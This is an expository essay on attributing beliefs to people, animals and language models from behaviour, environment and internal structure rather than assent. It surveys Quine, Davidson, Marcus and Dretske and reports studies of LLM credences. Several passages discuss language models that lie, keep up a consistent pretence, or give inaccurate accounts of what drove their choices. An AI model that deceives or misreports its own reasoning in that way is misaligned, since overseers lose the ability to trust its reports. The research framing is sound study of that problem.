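# Attributing beliefs from environment and internal structure instead of assent

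## What is it to attribute a belief, and where does assent come in?

To attribute a belief to a person, an animal or a machine is to say that it takes something to be true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Propositional Attitudes* places this practice at the centre of how people explain and predict one another. We usually find out what people believe by asking them and noting which sentences they accept. Philosophers call this acceptance assent, which means saying yes, or something equivalent, when someone puts a sentence as a question. Asking is no use with a dog and of doubtful use with a chatbot, which answers almost any question fluently whether or not anything like a belief lies behind the answer. Another approach is to examine the system's environment, what evolution, upbringing or training fitted it to do, and how its internal states work.

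Suppose Ruth leaves a party at twenty to eleven because she believes that the last bus goes at eleven. She believes a proposition, which is something that a declarative sentence expresses and that can be true or false. A German sentence with the same meaning expresses the same proposition. Other people can take different attitudes to it. Her brother doubts that the last bus goes at eleven, and her host hopes that it doesn't. The content of Ruth's belief is how things would have to be for the belief to be true. She can have the belief without thinking about buses, as she did while she was dancing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Belief* (2006) points out that only a few of a person's beliefs can be at the front of the mind at any moment.

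Belief also comes in degrees. A credence is a degree of belief on a scale from 0 (certain that the proposition is false) to 1 (certain that it is true), and the standard way to measure it is with a bet. If Ruth thinks the last bus is three times as likely to go at eleven as not, her credence is 0.75, and she should pay up to 75 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it does and nothing if it doesn't. Having a high enough credence in something may not be the same as believing it. Someone who holds one ticket in a large fair lottery may have a credence of 0.9999 that it will lose and still regard the matter as open, while flatly believing, with a lower credence, that her son is at school.

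Ruth's early exit is evidence that she believes the last bus goes at eleven only if we also assume, for example, that she wants to get home and thinks the bus stop is some way off. A guest who shares the belief but plans to sleep on the sofa will stay. The same belief can go with almost any behaviour, given suitable desires and other beliefs. Ruth's assent also needs interpreting, because her "yes" to "Does the last bus go at eleven?" is informative only to someone who already knows what the question means to her.

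### Quine's field linguist

In 1960 the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist who lacks that knowledge and has to translate the language of a people no outsider has met, without an interpreter or a related language to go by. He called the task radical translation. The linguist can observe what affects the speaker's senses and what the speaker does, including the sounds he makes. When a rabbit runs past and the speaker says "Gavagai", the linguist writes down "Rabbit" as a first guess.

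A linguist cannot confirm the guess by listening alone. Suppose the language has three one-word sentences that mean "Animal", "White" and "Rabbit". A speaker who sees a white rabbit volunteers only one of them. A linguist who only collects remarks ends up with three sets of occasions that never overlap, and cannot discover that the speaker would have accepted "Animal" every time he said "Rabbit". So the linguist has to ask "Gavagai?" in one situation after another and watch whether the speaker agrees.

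That requires knowing what agreement looks like. Gestures are a poor guide, because they differ between cultures. Suppose the speaker's two common replies are "Evet" and "Yok". Quine proposed that the linguist repeat the speaker's remarks back to him. If the speaker regularly answers "Evet", then "Evet" probably means yes. The linguist can also reply to the speaker with each word and see which one leaves him calmer. Neither test is conclusive, so the linguist's identification of a yes is still a hypothesis about the speaker, and Quine accepted that a linguist who runs into great difficulty later may have to discard it and guess again.

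Once the linguist has provisionally identified assent and dissent, the linguist gathers cases to test whether the speaker assents to "Gavagai?" in just those conditions in which the linguist would assent to "Rabbit?". The conditions must also cause the assent. Someone who knows that a friend is away tracking a giraffe will say so all day, whatever is in front of him. Quine's check is to ask the question and get a no, present the rabbit, and ask again. If the answer changes to yes, the sight of the rabbit prompted it. He defined the *stimulus meaning* of a sentence, for one speaker at one time, as the pair of two classes of sensory stimulations, those that would prompt assent to it and those that would prompt dissent. He used stimulations rather than rabbits in the definition because a good enough fake rabbit would prompt the same answer.

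Stimulus meaning falls short of meaning, as one of Quine's examples shows. A speaker glimpses a movement in the grass and sees a local fly that he knows hovers around rabbits. He assents to "Gavagai?", but the linguist, who has the same view and doesn't know about the fly, would not assent to "Rabbit?". One could say that the speaker knows something about flies, or that flies have become part of what "Gavagai" means, and Quine held that no experiment can distinguish these descriptions. A speaker may also say no when he can plainly see a rabbit's ears, because he thinks he is being asked whether the animal is in position for a shot. Whether a speaker assents therefore depends on what the words mean, what he believes, and what he thinks the questioner is after.

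The best-known difficulty remains even if every answer matches. "Gavagai" might refer to rabbits, brief temporal stages of rabbits, undetached rabbit parts, the single scattered object that all rabbits make up, or the abstract property of rabbithood. Whenever one of these is in view, so are the rest. Pointing does not help, because a finger aimed at a rabbit is also aimed at a rabbit part and a rabbit stage. To ask "Is this the same gavagai as that one?", the linguist must first translate "is the same as", and that translation can also be adjusted. If the speaker assents to a sentence that the linguist reads as "This rabbit is the same as that rabbit", a rival linguist can read it as "This rabbit part belongs to the same animal as that rabbit part" and predict the same assent.

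Quine concluded that linguists could write translation manuals that contradict one another even though each fits everything a people is disposed to say. He called this the indeterminacy of translation. He exempted a small part of language, including "not", "and" and "or", which linguists can identify from patterns of assent. A word for "not", for example, turns sentences that a speaker accepts into sentences that he rejects, and the reverse. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, Quine's view is that for most other expressions there is no fact of the matter about which translation is correct.

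### Davidson's starting point

Donald Davidson, whose mentor was Quine, reworked the thought experiment in 1973 under the name radical interpretation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Donald Davidson*, he changed the name partly because a translation may be into a language that the reader does not understand either. As well as pairing sentences with sentences, Davidson's interpreter states the conditions under which each of the speaker's sentences is true, and works out the speaker's beliefs in the process.

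The interpreter's basic evidence is that the speaker holds certain sentences true. Holding a sentence true is an attitude, so Davidson did not start from bare behaviour. *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) defends this choice by arguing that we can know that somebody holds a sentence true without knowing what the sentence means or which belief is involved, as when we watch a heated argument in a foreign language. Assent is the ordinary outward sign of the attitude, but the two differ, since a liar assents to sentences he does not hold true.

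Whether a speaker holds a sentence true depends on what the sentence means and what the speaker believes, and the interpreter knows neither. Davidson's example is a companion who watches a ketch sail past and says, "Look at that handsome yawl." (Both boats have two masts, but the smaller mast is in a different position.) His words alone don't settle whether he has mistaken the boat or uses "yawl" for what other people call a ketch and has a correct belief about it. The second explanation is more likely if his eyesight is good and he has a clear view.

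Davidson's way out, as Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas recount in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, was to hold one factor steady while studying the other. The interpreter assumes that the speaker mostly believes what she would believe in his place, and uses that assumption to work out the meanings. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Donald Davidson* sets out the procedure for "Gavagai", which comes in three steps:

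1. She records single cases: on Saturday at noon a speaker held "Gavagai!" true, and a rabbit was in his view.
2. After enough cases she generalises: speakers of this language hold "Gavagai!" true when, and only when, they can see a rabbit.
3. She concludes that "Gavagai!" *is* true, for a given speaker at a given time, if and only if that speaker can see a rabbit then.

The passage from the second step to the third, from what speakers hold true to what is true, depends on assuming that they are generally right about rabbits in plain view. This is part of the principle of charity. The name comes from the philosopher Neil Wilson, who used it in the late 1950s for a rule about proper names. If a man says that Caesar conquered Gaul, crossed the Rubicon, died on the Ides of March and married Boadicea, take "Caesar" to stand for whoever makes most of those statements true. Davidson's version covers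 a speaker's whole body of belief and has two sides. One is coherence: the interpreter assumes that the speaker's beliefs hang together logically. The other is correspondence: she assumes that his beliefs, above all about things in front of him, are mostly true by her own lights. (What causes those beliefs matters a good deal to Davidson's account of their content.)

The principle of charity requires an interpreter to assume that a speaker is right about most things. Davidson argued that without this assumption she has no way of assigning meanings, and so no way of identifying a mistake either. Once she has made it, she should still attribute a false belief where the facts would explain one, such as when the light was bad or the speaker has an odd theory about rabbits. But she ends up attributing a large part of her own view of the world to the speaker. That seems harmless between human beings,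 who have similar senses and needs, but the assumption needs a separate defence for a creature or a machine that may sort the world differently.

Charity does not single out one interpretation. Davidson agreed with Quine that several can fit all the evidence, but this troubled him much less. He compared them to the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales, which record the same temperature as 20 and 68 degrees. The comparison is reassuring as long as some rule converts one interpretation into the other, as one does for rabbits and rabbit stages, but less so if the interpretations differ about what the speaker believes and no such rule exists.

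### From a yes to a belief

When Ruth says yes to "The last bus goes at eleven", her friends remove the quotation marks and report that she believes that the last bus goes at eleven. In 1979 the philosopher Saul Kripke stated the rule behind this habit and called it the disquotational principle. Under this principle, if a normal speaker of English sincerely assents to a sentence after reflection, she believes what the sentence expresses. "Normal" means that she uses the words as others do, "sincerely" excludes lying and acting, and "after reflection" excludes slips. Kripke also gave a stronger version, on which a speaker who is not reticent is disposed to such assent if and only if she has the belief. Both versions let us infer a belief from assent, but only the stronger one lets us infer from a refusal to assent that the speaker lacks the belief.

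The principle assumes that the speaker uses English words in the normal way. This is usually safe within a shared language, but an observer who can assume it has already solved most of the problem of interpretation that Quine and Davidson were trying to solve.

What counts as evidence that somebody has a belief is a different question from what makes it the case that they have it. A high thermometer reading is evidence of a fever, but the fever does not consist in the reading. Sugar's dissolving in water is evidence that it is soluble, and being soluble is nothing more than being disposed to dissolve. Philosophers disagree about whether assent is only evidence of belief, or whether having a belief consists in being disposed to assent. *Disquotation and Proper Names* (2005) reports that the philosopher Robert Brandom found two principles with different functions in Kripke's formulation. Brandom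 did not object to the first, on which a sincere avowal is the best evidence, or at least very strong evidence, for ascribing a belief. One can accept this principle and still deny that belief consists in a disposition to assent.

Philosophers who tie belief to dispositions rarely consider only the disposition to assent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on belief lists several others, all of which Ruth has: she would be surprised to see a bus at midnight, she would accept what follows from an eleven o'clock departure, and she relies on the time in making her plans. Dispositionalists hold that to believe something is to have such dispositions. Representationalists treat the same conduct as a sign of belief, and hold that Ruth believes the proposition because one of her internal states represents it and plays the right role in her thinking. Interpretationists such as Davidson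 hold that to have beliefs is to behave in a pattern that an interpreter could in principle make sense of by attributing them.

Representationalists and interpretationists understand indeterminacy differently. Suppose two interpretations fit all of a subject's behaviour. If beliefs are internal representations, it is still an open question which interpretation is correct, and examining the subject's internal structure might settle it. An interpretationist can reply that there is no further fact to find.

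Besides assent, three kinds of evidence bear on what a system believes:

- Its observable surroundings show what its states and responses vary with, as the rabbits did for the linguist.
- Its niche, meaning the conditions and tasks to which selection, learning or training has fitted it, indicates which features of the world it had to keep track of in order to succeed.
- Its internal structure, meaning its inner states, how they are organised and what they cause, can show whether anything inside does the work of a belief. (David Lewis's version of radical interpretation, from 1974, starts from all the physical facts about a person, inside and out.)

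### How a language model works

A language model is a program that computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is. It first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. A neural network, a long chain of arithmetical operations governed by billions of adjustable numbers called weights, then transforms those lists layer by layer. Researchers call the intermediate results activations. The network finally produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. During pre-training, developers run the network over a huge amount of text and adjust the weights after each batch to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. Mathematically, they minimise the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network gave to the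 correct next token. The correct token is the one that appeared in the text, whether or not the sentence is true. Developers then train the model further by having people or other models rate its answers and adjusting the weights to favour answers like the highly rated ones. On tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics and programming, they adjust the weights to favour successful attempts. Assent from such a system is a token like any other. Asked whether the last bus goes at eleven, a model might give "Yes" a probability of 0.8. That figure is the chance that the model will answer yes, and treating it as the model's credence about the bus requires a further argument.

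## Why can assent mislead about belief?

In papers from 1983 and 1990, and again in 1995, the American philosopher and logician Ruth Barcan Marcus argued that her colleagues tied belief far too closely to language. She criticised "language-centred" accounts of belief, which roughly amount to Kripke's stronger disquotational principle. She rejected that principle in both directions, because she thought that a creature can believe something without assenting to any sentence and that a person can sincerely assent to something she doesn't believe.

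### Belief without assent

In the 1990 paper, a man called Jean and his dog, Fido, are in a desert and very thirsty. They see a mirage that looks like water, and both hurry towards it. We explain Jean's hurry by saying that he wants to drink and believes there is something drinkable ahead. Marcus saw no reason to deny Fido the same explanation, since the dog is doing the same thing in the same circumstances.

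Marcus was more careful about what exactly Fido believes. Saying that he recognises *water* goes further than saying that he takes something to be drinkable. Whether he does recognise water depends partly on whether dogs can tell it from other liquids about as well as we can, which would have to be tested. Wilkinson (2013), in *The Status of Delusion in the Light of Marcus's Revisionary Proposals*, defends the vaguer attribution as safer because it leaves less to get wrong.

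People also have beliefs they have never put into words. A woman may realise at forty that she has always believed her parents preferred her brother. Marcus pointed out that if believing required verbalising, nobody could discover a belief and then report it. R. B. Braithwaite had come close to her view in the 1930s, when he held that to believe a proposition is to entertain it and to be disposed to act as if it were true. In the notes to her 1990 paper, *Some Revisionary Proposals About Belief and Believing*, Marcus objected that the requirement to entertain the proposition excludes unconscious beliefs and the beliefs of all creatures without language.

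### Assent without belief

Marcus wrote in 1983 that the sentences we assent to, "however sincerely", are often poor indicators of what we believe. She had self-deception in mind, which Wilkinson discusses in more detail. One of his examples is a boss who says he believes in the equality of the sexes while running a demonstrably sexist hiring policy. The boss may be sincere but mistaken about what he believes.

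Wilkinson's main case is the Capgras delusion, in which patients say that an identical-looking impostor has replaced someone close to them. A man who really thought this about his father would presumably want to know where his father was. The patient DS showed no such concern, and calmly said of the supposed impostor, "He's a nice guy, doctor, but he's not my father." Another patient once urged his wife to come with him to report her own disappearance, but most of the time he was pleased with the "double" and courted her. Wilkinson concludes that some of these patients do not believe what they sincerely say. Philosophers who count delusions as beliefs point out that the Capgras delusion leads to violence against the "impostor" in 18% of cases, and Wilkinson accepts that a patient who frantically rang the police would have the belief, however bad the reasons for it.

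If sincere assent doesn't guarantee belief, something else has to explain why people sincerely assent. Wilkinson suggests that a person who sincerely asserts something believes that she believes it. That is a belief about herself, and it can be wrong like any other belief.

### Marcus's alternative

Marcus defined belief as a disposition to act. In her 1995 formulation, an agent believes that S if and only if, given the agent's desires, needs and other psychological states, and the external circumstances, the agent will act as if S obtained. S is a state of affairs, an arrangement of objects, properties and relations, such as there being water over that dune. Because S is not a sentence, both Fido and Jean can believe it.

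Speaking is a way of acting, so assent still counts as evidence of belief on this account, but it doesn't override all other evidence. The account also changes what counts as rational. Marcus called an agent perfectly rational when all the behavioural signs of belief fit together, so a man who says he loves someone and treats her cruelly is irrational even if he has made no mistake in logic.

The definition led Marcus to claim that nobody can believe an impossible state of affairs, because nobody can act as if one obtained. She used this claim to answer a puzzle of Kripke's. Pierre, a Frenchman, assents to "Londres est jolie" because of what he has heard. He then moves to an ugly part of London, learns English there, and assents to "London is not pretty" without realising that it is the same city. Marcus held that a name means simply the thing it names. On that theory, taking Pierre at his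 word gives him a contradictory belief, although he has made no logical error. *Barcan Marcus on Belief and Rationality* (Olsson, 2015) reconstructs her amended principle as letting us infer belief from assent only where what the sentence expresses is possible.

Olsson objects that this leaves Pierre with two beliefs that cannot both be true, which is nearly as bad. Richard (2013), in *Marcus on Belief and Belief in the Impossible*, challenges Marcus on her own terms with the example of a dog that habitually puts down one piece of meat, fetches a second, stacks them and carries off both. While crossing a stream on a plank, the dog puts down its meat to fetch the piece it sees in the water, which is a reflection of the same piece. It is therefore planning to stack the meat on top of itself. The dog seems to believe something impossible without assenting to any sentence. Marcus herself was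 undecided, and eventually proposed the ban on impossible beliefs as a revision of the concept of belief. Her argument about assent doesn't need this ban, since an employer can treat women fairly.

A more serious difficulty is that the definition mentions the agent's desires and other beliefs. Wilkinson treats physical action as overriding evidence because it commits the agent more than speech does. Someone who walks across a bridge over a ravine risks much more than someone who only says it is safe. But a man who refuses to cross may just be afraid of heights, and a guest who won't touch soup from a brand-new bedpan may be certain that the bedpan is clean. In both cases, what the person says is better evidence of the belief than what they do. Marcus can count fear and disgust among the "other psychological states" in her definition, but then an observer has to know about them before she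 can infer a belief from an action, and the usual way to find out is to ask. Richard sees some merit in explaining belief by behavioural dispositions, but thinks that simply defining it that way was a mistake. *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* adds dispositions to think and feel to the behavioural ones, and allows for in-between cases, in which neither ascribing a belief nor denying it is quite right. The boss with the sexist hiring policy could well be one of them.

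### Is assent still the best evidence?

A defender of assent can fall back on the principle that Brandom let stand, and treat assent only as the best evidence of belief. The case for this is strongest where beliefs differ in detail. When the party guest left at twenty to eleven, her behaviour fitted a belief that the last bus went at eleven, or at five past, or that it went at ten past but the driver was often early. Watching her leave would not show which of these she believed, but asking her one question would.

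Marcus granted most of this. She saw a kernel of truth in the linguistic view, because it is hard to describe another's beliefs precisely, especially when the believer cannot confirm the description. She was right about bus times and anything else distant, abstract or exact. But a patient experimenter can learn more detail from behaviour than this suggests, for example by offering Fido water alongside several other clear liquids. Words can also produce detail that corresponds to nothing in the world, as when Pierre gives different answers about London and Londres.

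The reliability of assent also depends on the subject matter. Assent is likely to be more reliable on plain matters of fact outside the speaker than on what moves the speaker to act. The sexist boss, for example, is probably very reliable about when the last bus leaves but unreliable about how he chooses between job applicants.

### The Minimal Assent Connection

Marcus mentioned machines only in passing, noting that a computer with rules of deduction and a single stored contradiction would affirm any sentence. She saw no problem of coherence, in her sense, as long as no action depended on the computer's output. By contrast, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, calculate a model's credences from its affirmations alone. They call the link between affirmations and credences the Minimal Assent Connection.

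Hofweber and colleagues start with the probability that the model gives to "yes" as the next token after the question "Is it the case that *p*?" Suppose that *p* is the proposition that the last bus goes at eleven, and that "yes" gets 0.40. This understates how strongly the model believes *p*, because the model might also have agreed by saying "yeah", "indeed" or "I couldn't agree more". They therefore add up the probabilities of all the replies that amount to agreement, which come to, say, 0.45. (The probability of a longer reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it.) They do the same for "no", "never" and other replies that amount to disagreement, which come to, say, 0.05.

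That leaves 0.50 for replies that do neither, such as a statement that an AI language model cannot address issues of this nature. These evasions would also drag the figure down, even though they may have nothing to do with whether the model believes *p*. So Hofweber and colleagues leave them out and take the share of assent among the replies that remain:

credence in *p* = assent probability / (assent probability + dissent probability)

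In the example this is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05), or 0.9. They also offer a shortcut that counts only "yes" and "no", since nobody can list every way of agreeing. If "no" on its own had a probability of 0.04, the shortcut would give 0.40 / 0.44, or about 0.91. How close the shortcut comes for a real model has to be measured case by case.

Hofweber and colleagues exclude replies such as "I am quite sure that *p*" from the count. A well-functioning model should say that it is sure only when its credence is high, and we can't check this if those replies were used to calculate the credence. The formula also doesn't require the credences in *p* and not-*p* to add up to 1. If a model scored 0.9 on both, Hofweber and colleagues would attribute that to the model's irrationality and keep the measure.

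The formula's weak point is that it leaves out evasions and counts only "yes" and "no" answers. This is harmless if a model evades for reasons unconnected with the answer. But suppose a press officer is asked whether the company is solvent, and says "yes" one time in ten and "no comment" the other nine. He never says "no", so the formula gives him a credence of 1, even though he may be evading because he doubts that the company is solvent. Chatbots' evasions may well be connected with the answer too, because developers train them to decline some questions and to be tactful about others.

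Hofweber and colleagues call what they measure "revealed belief". They also argue that a model has beliefs only if its training or design gives its states the aim of truth. They say outright that their approach will not work for models that have developed the ability to lie. Lying is asserting something contrary to what one believes, so a formula that equates believing something with being likely to assert it can't detect a lie. If a model answers "yes" with a probability of 0.99 while everything else about it depends on the answer being no, the formula still gives it a credence of 0.99. Detecting the lie would require a way of identifying the model's beliefs that doesn't rely on its answers, and Hofweber and colleagues are unsure whether there is one.

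### What models say about their own choices

Marcus compared what people say with what they do. Freedman and Toni (June 2026) made a similar comparison for language models in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*. They gave a model two options, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes, with each option better than the other on at least one. In one version, the options were drugs rated on efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. The model had to choose the drug with the better five-year outcome for patients and then name the one attribute that had mattered most. Other versions used public policies and software. They tested four fairly small models, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, each with and without extended reasoning.

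To find out what was driving the choices, Freedman and Toni fitted a logistic regression, a statistical model for either-or outcomes, to each model's answers on 400 problems per theme. The regression gives each attribute a weight and multiplies it by the difference between the two options on that attribute. If safety has a weight of 1.5, and drug A is high on safety (1) while drug B is low (−1), safety contributes 1.5 × 2 = 3 towards choosing A. The attribute that contributes most to the predicted choice is the inferred driver. They then gave the models 100 new problems per theme, in four layouts and three times over.

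The regression predicted 80.4% of the new choices, so the models were clearly weighing the attributes in some regular way. The attribute that a model named matched the inferred driver 61.0% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from naming one of the four at random. The match rate ranged from 36.8% for GPT-5-nano without extended reasoning on software to 85.2% for GPT-5-mini with extended reasoning on policy. Asking the same model afresh to score how decisive each attribute was gave a similar overall rate, 61.3%.

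Some of the mismatches are understandable, because asking which attribute mattered most makes little sense when two contribute almost equally. Models disagreed with the regression 42.0% of the time in the quarter of cases where the top two attributes were closest together, against 11.0% in the quarter where one attribute was well ahead. The models also weren't naming attributes at random. When Freedman and Toni replaced durability with an irrelevant attribute, either the symmetry of the packaging or the thickness of the label's border, models named it in at most 0.3% of cases.

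The regression only reconstructs what drove the model's choices, so it could have been wrong where it differed from the model's account. Freedman and Toni tested this on 314 cases in which the attribute the model named differed from the driver the regression inferred, by removing one or the other from the problem. Removing the inferred driver changed the model's choice in 59.2% of cases, compared with 36.0% for the named attribute. When the two disagreed, the record of past choices was therefore usually a better guide than the model's account, though the named attribute often had some influence too.

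These reports are about the model itself. A model that cites efficacy as its reason, when the actual reason was safety, may still be right about how safe the drug is. It is in a similar position to Wilkinson's boss, and the result gives no reason to distrust its statements about drugs.

### Stated probabilities and decisions

Assent is a much better guide to belief on questions about the world. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (September 2026), Smolin and Wilder tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B up to GPT-5.6 Terra, on 500 cases in each of three areas. The models had to judge whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result.

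For every case they collected 16 separate answers. One was a numerical probability, two were ratings of likelihood on five-point scales, and 13 were decisions, such as whether to screen the patient. Most of the decisions came in matched sets. A question might tell the model to screen if the probability of disease was at least one in three, state that missing a sick patient was twice as bad as screening a healthy one, or offer a bet that gained two points if the patient was ill and lost one if not. Someone who maximises expected gain would switch from no to yes at a probability of one third in all three.

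Smolin and Wilder then asked whether a single number per case, between 0 and 1, could account for all 16 answers. They call this number *z* and read it as the model's degree of belief. Their equation for a decision is

log-odds of saying yes = α + β × log-odds of *z*

where α and β are fixed for each type of question and β has to be positive, so that a stronger belief always makes a yes more likely. The restriction matters. As Wilder explains in a blog post, one can make sense of any behaviour at all by attributing sufficiently bizarre beliefs and preferences, so an attribution is only informative if it has to meet some standard of rationality.

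They estimated *z* for new cases from the three probability answers and used it to predict the decisions, then did the reverse. For highly capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. Giving each case two hidden numbers instead of one brought no detectable improvement.

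Smolin and Wilder also tried predicting each of the other answers from the stated probability alone. In the best models, this achieved over 90% of the above-chance predictive performance they got from using all the available answers. On questions like these, the evidence plainly favours asking. Anyone who wants to know how likely a capable model takes kidney disease to be will gain little by inferring a number from its decisions instead of asking for one. Asking works less well for weak models, whose stated probabilities were less predictive of their decisions. Their decisions also shifted with the wording. They often needed a higher *z* to accept a bet than to act on an equivalent instruction, although Smolin and Wilder allow that this could be aversion to risk.

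Smolin and Wilder got a better result than Freedman and Toni, as we would expect from the difference in subject matter, since a patient's kidneys are outside the model and the reasons for its choice are inside it. But Smolin and Wilder's strongest models were also more capable than any Freedman and Toni used, and we can't tell from the two studies how much of the gap is due to that.

A stated probability also depends on the reasoning that leads up to it. Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, write five passages of reasoning about the same case, and asked for a probability five times after each passage. About half the variation in the answers came from which passage the model had written. Applying the Minimal Assent Connection straight after the question would miss whatever the model was about to work out.

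The "decisions" in this study were also multiple-choice answers. No patient went for screening and no model stood to lose anything by a bad bet, so the study compared some of a model's words with others. The method can detect a model that states one probability and bases its decisions on another, but if a model kept up the same pretence through all 16 answers, *z* would measure the pretence.

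## How can a system's surroundings show what it believes?

A subject's surroundings provide a separate check on what it believes, even when all its answers agree with one another. If a man says the same unfamiliar word whenever snow falls and at no other time, he is probably talking about snow. Several philosophers have built theories on this idea, holding that in basic cases a belief is about whatever normally causes it.

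When a hawk flies between the sun and a chick in a farmyard, its shadow crosses the ground and a dark patch moves across the chick's retina. A group of cells in the chick's brain then fires, and the chick runs for cover. If the chick has a belief, the firing of those cells (N) is the obvious candidate, and what the belief is about should depend on what causes N.

This raises two problems. The first, which philosophers call the distality problem, is that the hawk, the shadow and the patch on the retina all cause N, so we need a way to determine which of them N is about. The second, the disjunction problem, is that pigeons sometimes cause N too. We want to say that the chick has then mistaken a pigeon for a hawk. But if N is about whatever causes it, then it is about hawks *or* pigeons, and the chick was right. Beliefs could then never be false, which is a serious flaw in the theory.

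### Davidson on causes and error

In a 1983 essay collected in *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective* (2001), Davidson points out that people who already understand each other can find out what someone believes before asking what caused the belief. A radical interpreter has only the causes to work from, so in the plainest cases she must take the cause of a belief to be the thing it is about.

The interpreter therefore cannot find a speaker wrong about nearly everything. If he says "Gavagai" when, and only when, a rabbit runs past, she has no reason to conclude that the word means "teapot" and that he keeps mistaking rabbits for teapots.

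The interpreter might be wrong herself, and two people who share a false picture of the world could still understand each other. Davidson replied by imagining a second interpreter who knows everything about the world and about what would make the speaker assent to any sentence. She would use the same method, so she too would find the speaker's beliefs largely true. Because she knows everything about the world, they would in fact be largely true.

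Davidson's argument limits how wrong a believer can be, but it allows the beliefs to be about something nobody would have guessed. Suppose a computer has always fed a brain in a vat the signals that eyes and ears would normally supply. The all-knowing interpreter would look for the regular causes of the brain's "rabbit" thoughts and find them in the computer. She would conclude that the thoughts are about some state of the program, not about rabbits, and that they are mostly true.

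Davidson also accepted that there is no useful way to count beliefs, so "largely right" is a rough expression. His method applies directly only to sentences that people accept or reject as visible circumstances change, such as "It's raining". The interpreter has to work out other sentences from their connections with these. She should attribute whichever errors make the speaker most intelligible overall. That works for people, who have thousands of other beliefs that make a mistake noticeable, but it is not much help with the chick and the pigeon.

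### Triangulation

Quine had tied meaning to the stimulation of a speaker's senses, but Davidson tied it to the object that causes the stimulation, such as a rabbit. In a 1992 essay he tried to justify this change, starting with a dog that has learned to salivate at the sound of a bell. Why say that the dog responds to the bell rather than to the vibrating air beside its ears? It would still salivate if the air vibrated in the same way without a bell. The vibrating air even seems the better choice, since more can go wrong between a distant cause and the response.

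Davidson's solution was to bring in a second creature. We find the dog's salivations similar to one another, and the ringings of the bell too. Nobody naturally groups the patterns the ringing makes in the air, and it would be hard to say what they have in common without mentioning bells. If we draw one line from the dog towards what it is reacting to and another from ourselves towards what we are reacting to, the lines meet at the bell. Davidson called this triangulation. He thought it was more than a method of finding out what the first creature is responding to, because without a second creature that question has no answer.

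Triangulation only partly settles what the chick in the farmyard is responding to. The cause it shares with the farmer is the hawk if he looks up and sees it, or the shadow if he is looking at the ground. This rules out the chick's retina, but the choice between hawk and shadow seems to depend on where the farmer happens to be looking. Davidson, who denied that dogs have beliefs at all, could reply that this is why thought requires language, since two speakers can tell each other which they mean. But it is hard to accept that a chick alone on an island is responding to nothing in particular when a hawk comes over.

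### Dretske on information

Fred Dretske wanted an account that needed no onlooker. He published it in 1981 as *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, and Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, summarised it. Information, he argued, existed before there was anyone to interpret it. His definition is that a signal *r* carries the information that *s* is *F* if and only if

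P(*s* is *F* | *r* and *k*) = 1, and P(*s* is *F* | *k*) < 1

Here *k* stands for what the receiver already knows. N carries the information that a hawk is overhead only if *k* and N together make it certain that one is, and *k* alone does not. The probability must also rest on a lawful connection, so a thermometer carries information about the temperature of the room it hangs in but not about the temperature of a room next door that happens to be just as warm.

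Dretske gave reasons for the demanding requirement that the probability be 1. One is his xerox principle, which says that if C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C carries the information that A. If a probability of 0.9 were enough, this principle could fail. The shadow might make a hawk 0.91 probable and N might make the shadow 0.91 probable, but N could then make the hawk only about 0.83 probable, so N would not carry the information that there is a hawk. Dretske also appealed to knowledge. Someone who draws a ball without looking from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones doesn't know that it is red.

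Suppes, in *Probability and information*, thought the requirement of certainty was a mistake, but not one that was fatal to the general plan. Dretske answered the obvious worry, that nothing is ever certain, by saying that we always treat some conditions as fixed. An engineer testing a voltmeter, for example, ignores the possibility that its spring will start to behave like putty. Dretske admitted that the choice of what to treat as fixed is partly pragmatic. On a farm where pigeons never come, N in the chick's brain therefore carries the information that there is a hawk, but the same N in the same brain doesn't carry it on a farm full of pigeons.

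Information in this sense can't be false, so Dretske still had to explain error, and he did so through learning. A child sees many birds and many things that aren't birds, and adults correct her until some structure in her head responds consistently to the information that something is a bird. Responding to that information is now the structure's function. When she later sees an aeroplane and says "bird", the structure has failed to perform its function, and she has a false belief.

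Jerry Fodor objected in 1984 that the distinction between the learning period and afterwards cannot explain error. If an aeroplane had flown over during the lessons, the child would have called it a bird then too. So she learned to detect birds or aeroplanes, and she makes no mistake when she later calls an aeroplane a bird. One response is to ask what the structure's biological function is.

Dretske did better on a related difficulty. Everything that carries the information that a liquid is water also carries the information that it contains oxygen. Yet a child who learns "water" has not learned a word for things containing oxygen, because she won't apply it to rust or air, which contain oxygen but aren't water. We can find out which of two features a system responds to by presenting one without the other.

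### Stalnaker on indication

A tree that has grown in normal seasons has one ring for each year of its life, so the rings indicate its age. Robert Stalnaker built his account of belief on this relation in *Inquiry*, his book of 1984. Stanley, in *"Assertion" and Intentionality*, sets out the definition. We believe that *p* because we are in a state that meets two conditions:

- Under optimal conditions, we are in that state only if *p*.
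- Under optimal conditions, we are in that state because *p*, or because of something that entails *p*.

Indication isn't enough for belief, because trees indicate things too and have no beliefs. Stalnaker added that someone who believes that *p* is disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy her desires if *p*, along with her other beliefs, were true. N meets this condition if the chick wants to stay alive, because running for cover would tend to keep it alive if a hawk were overhead.

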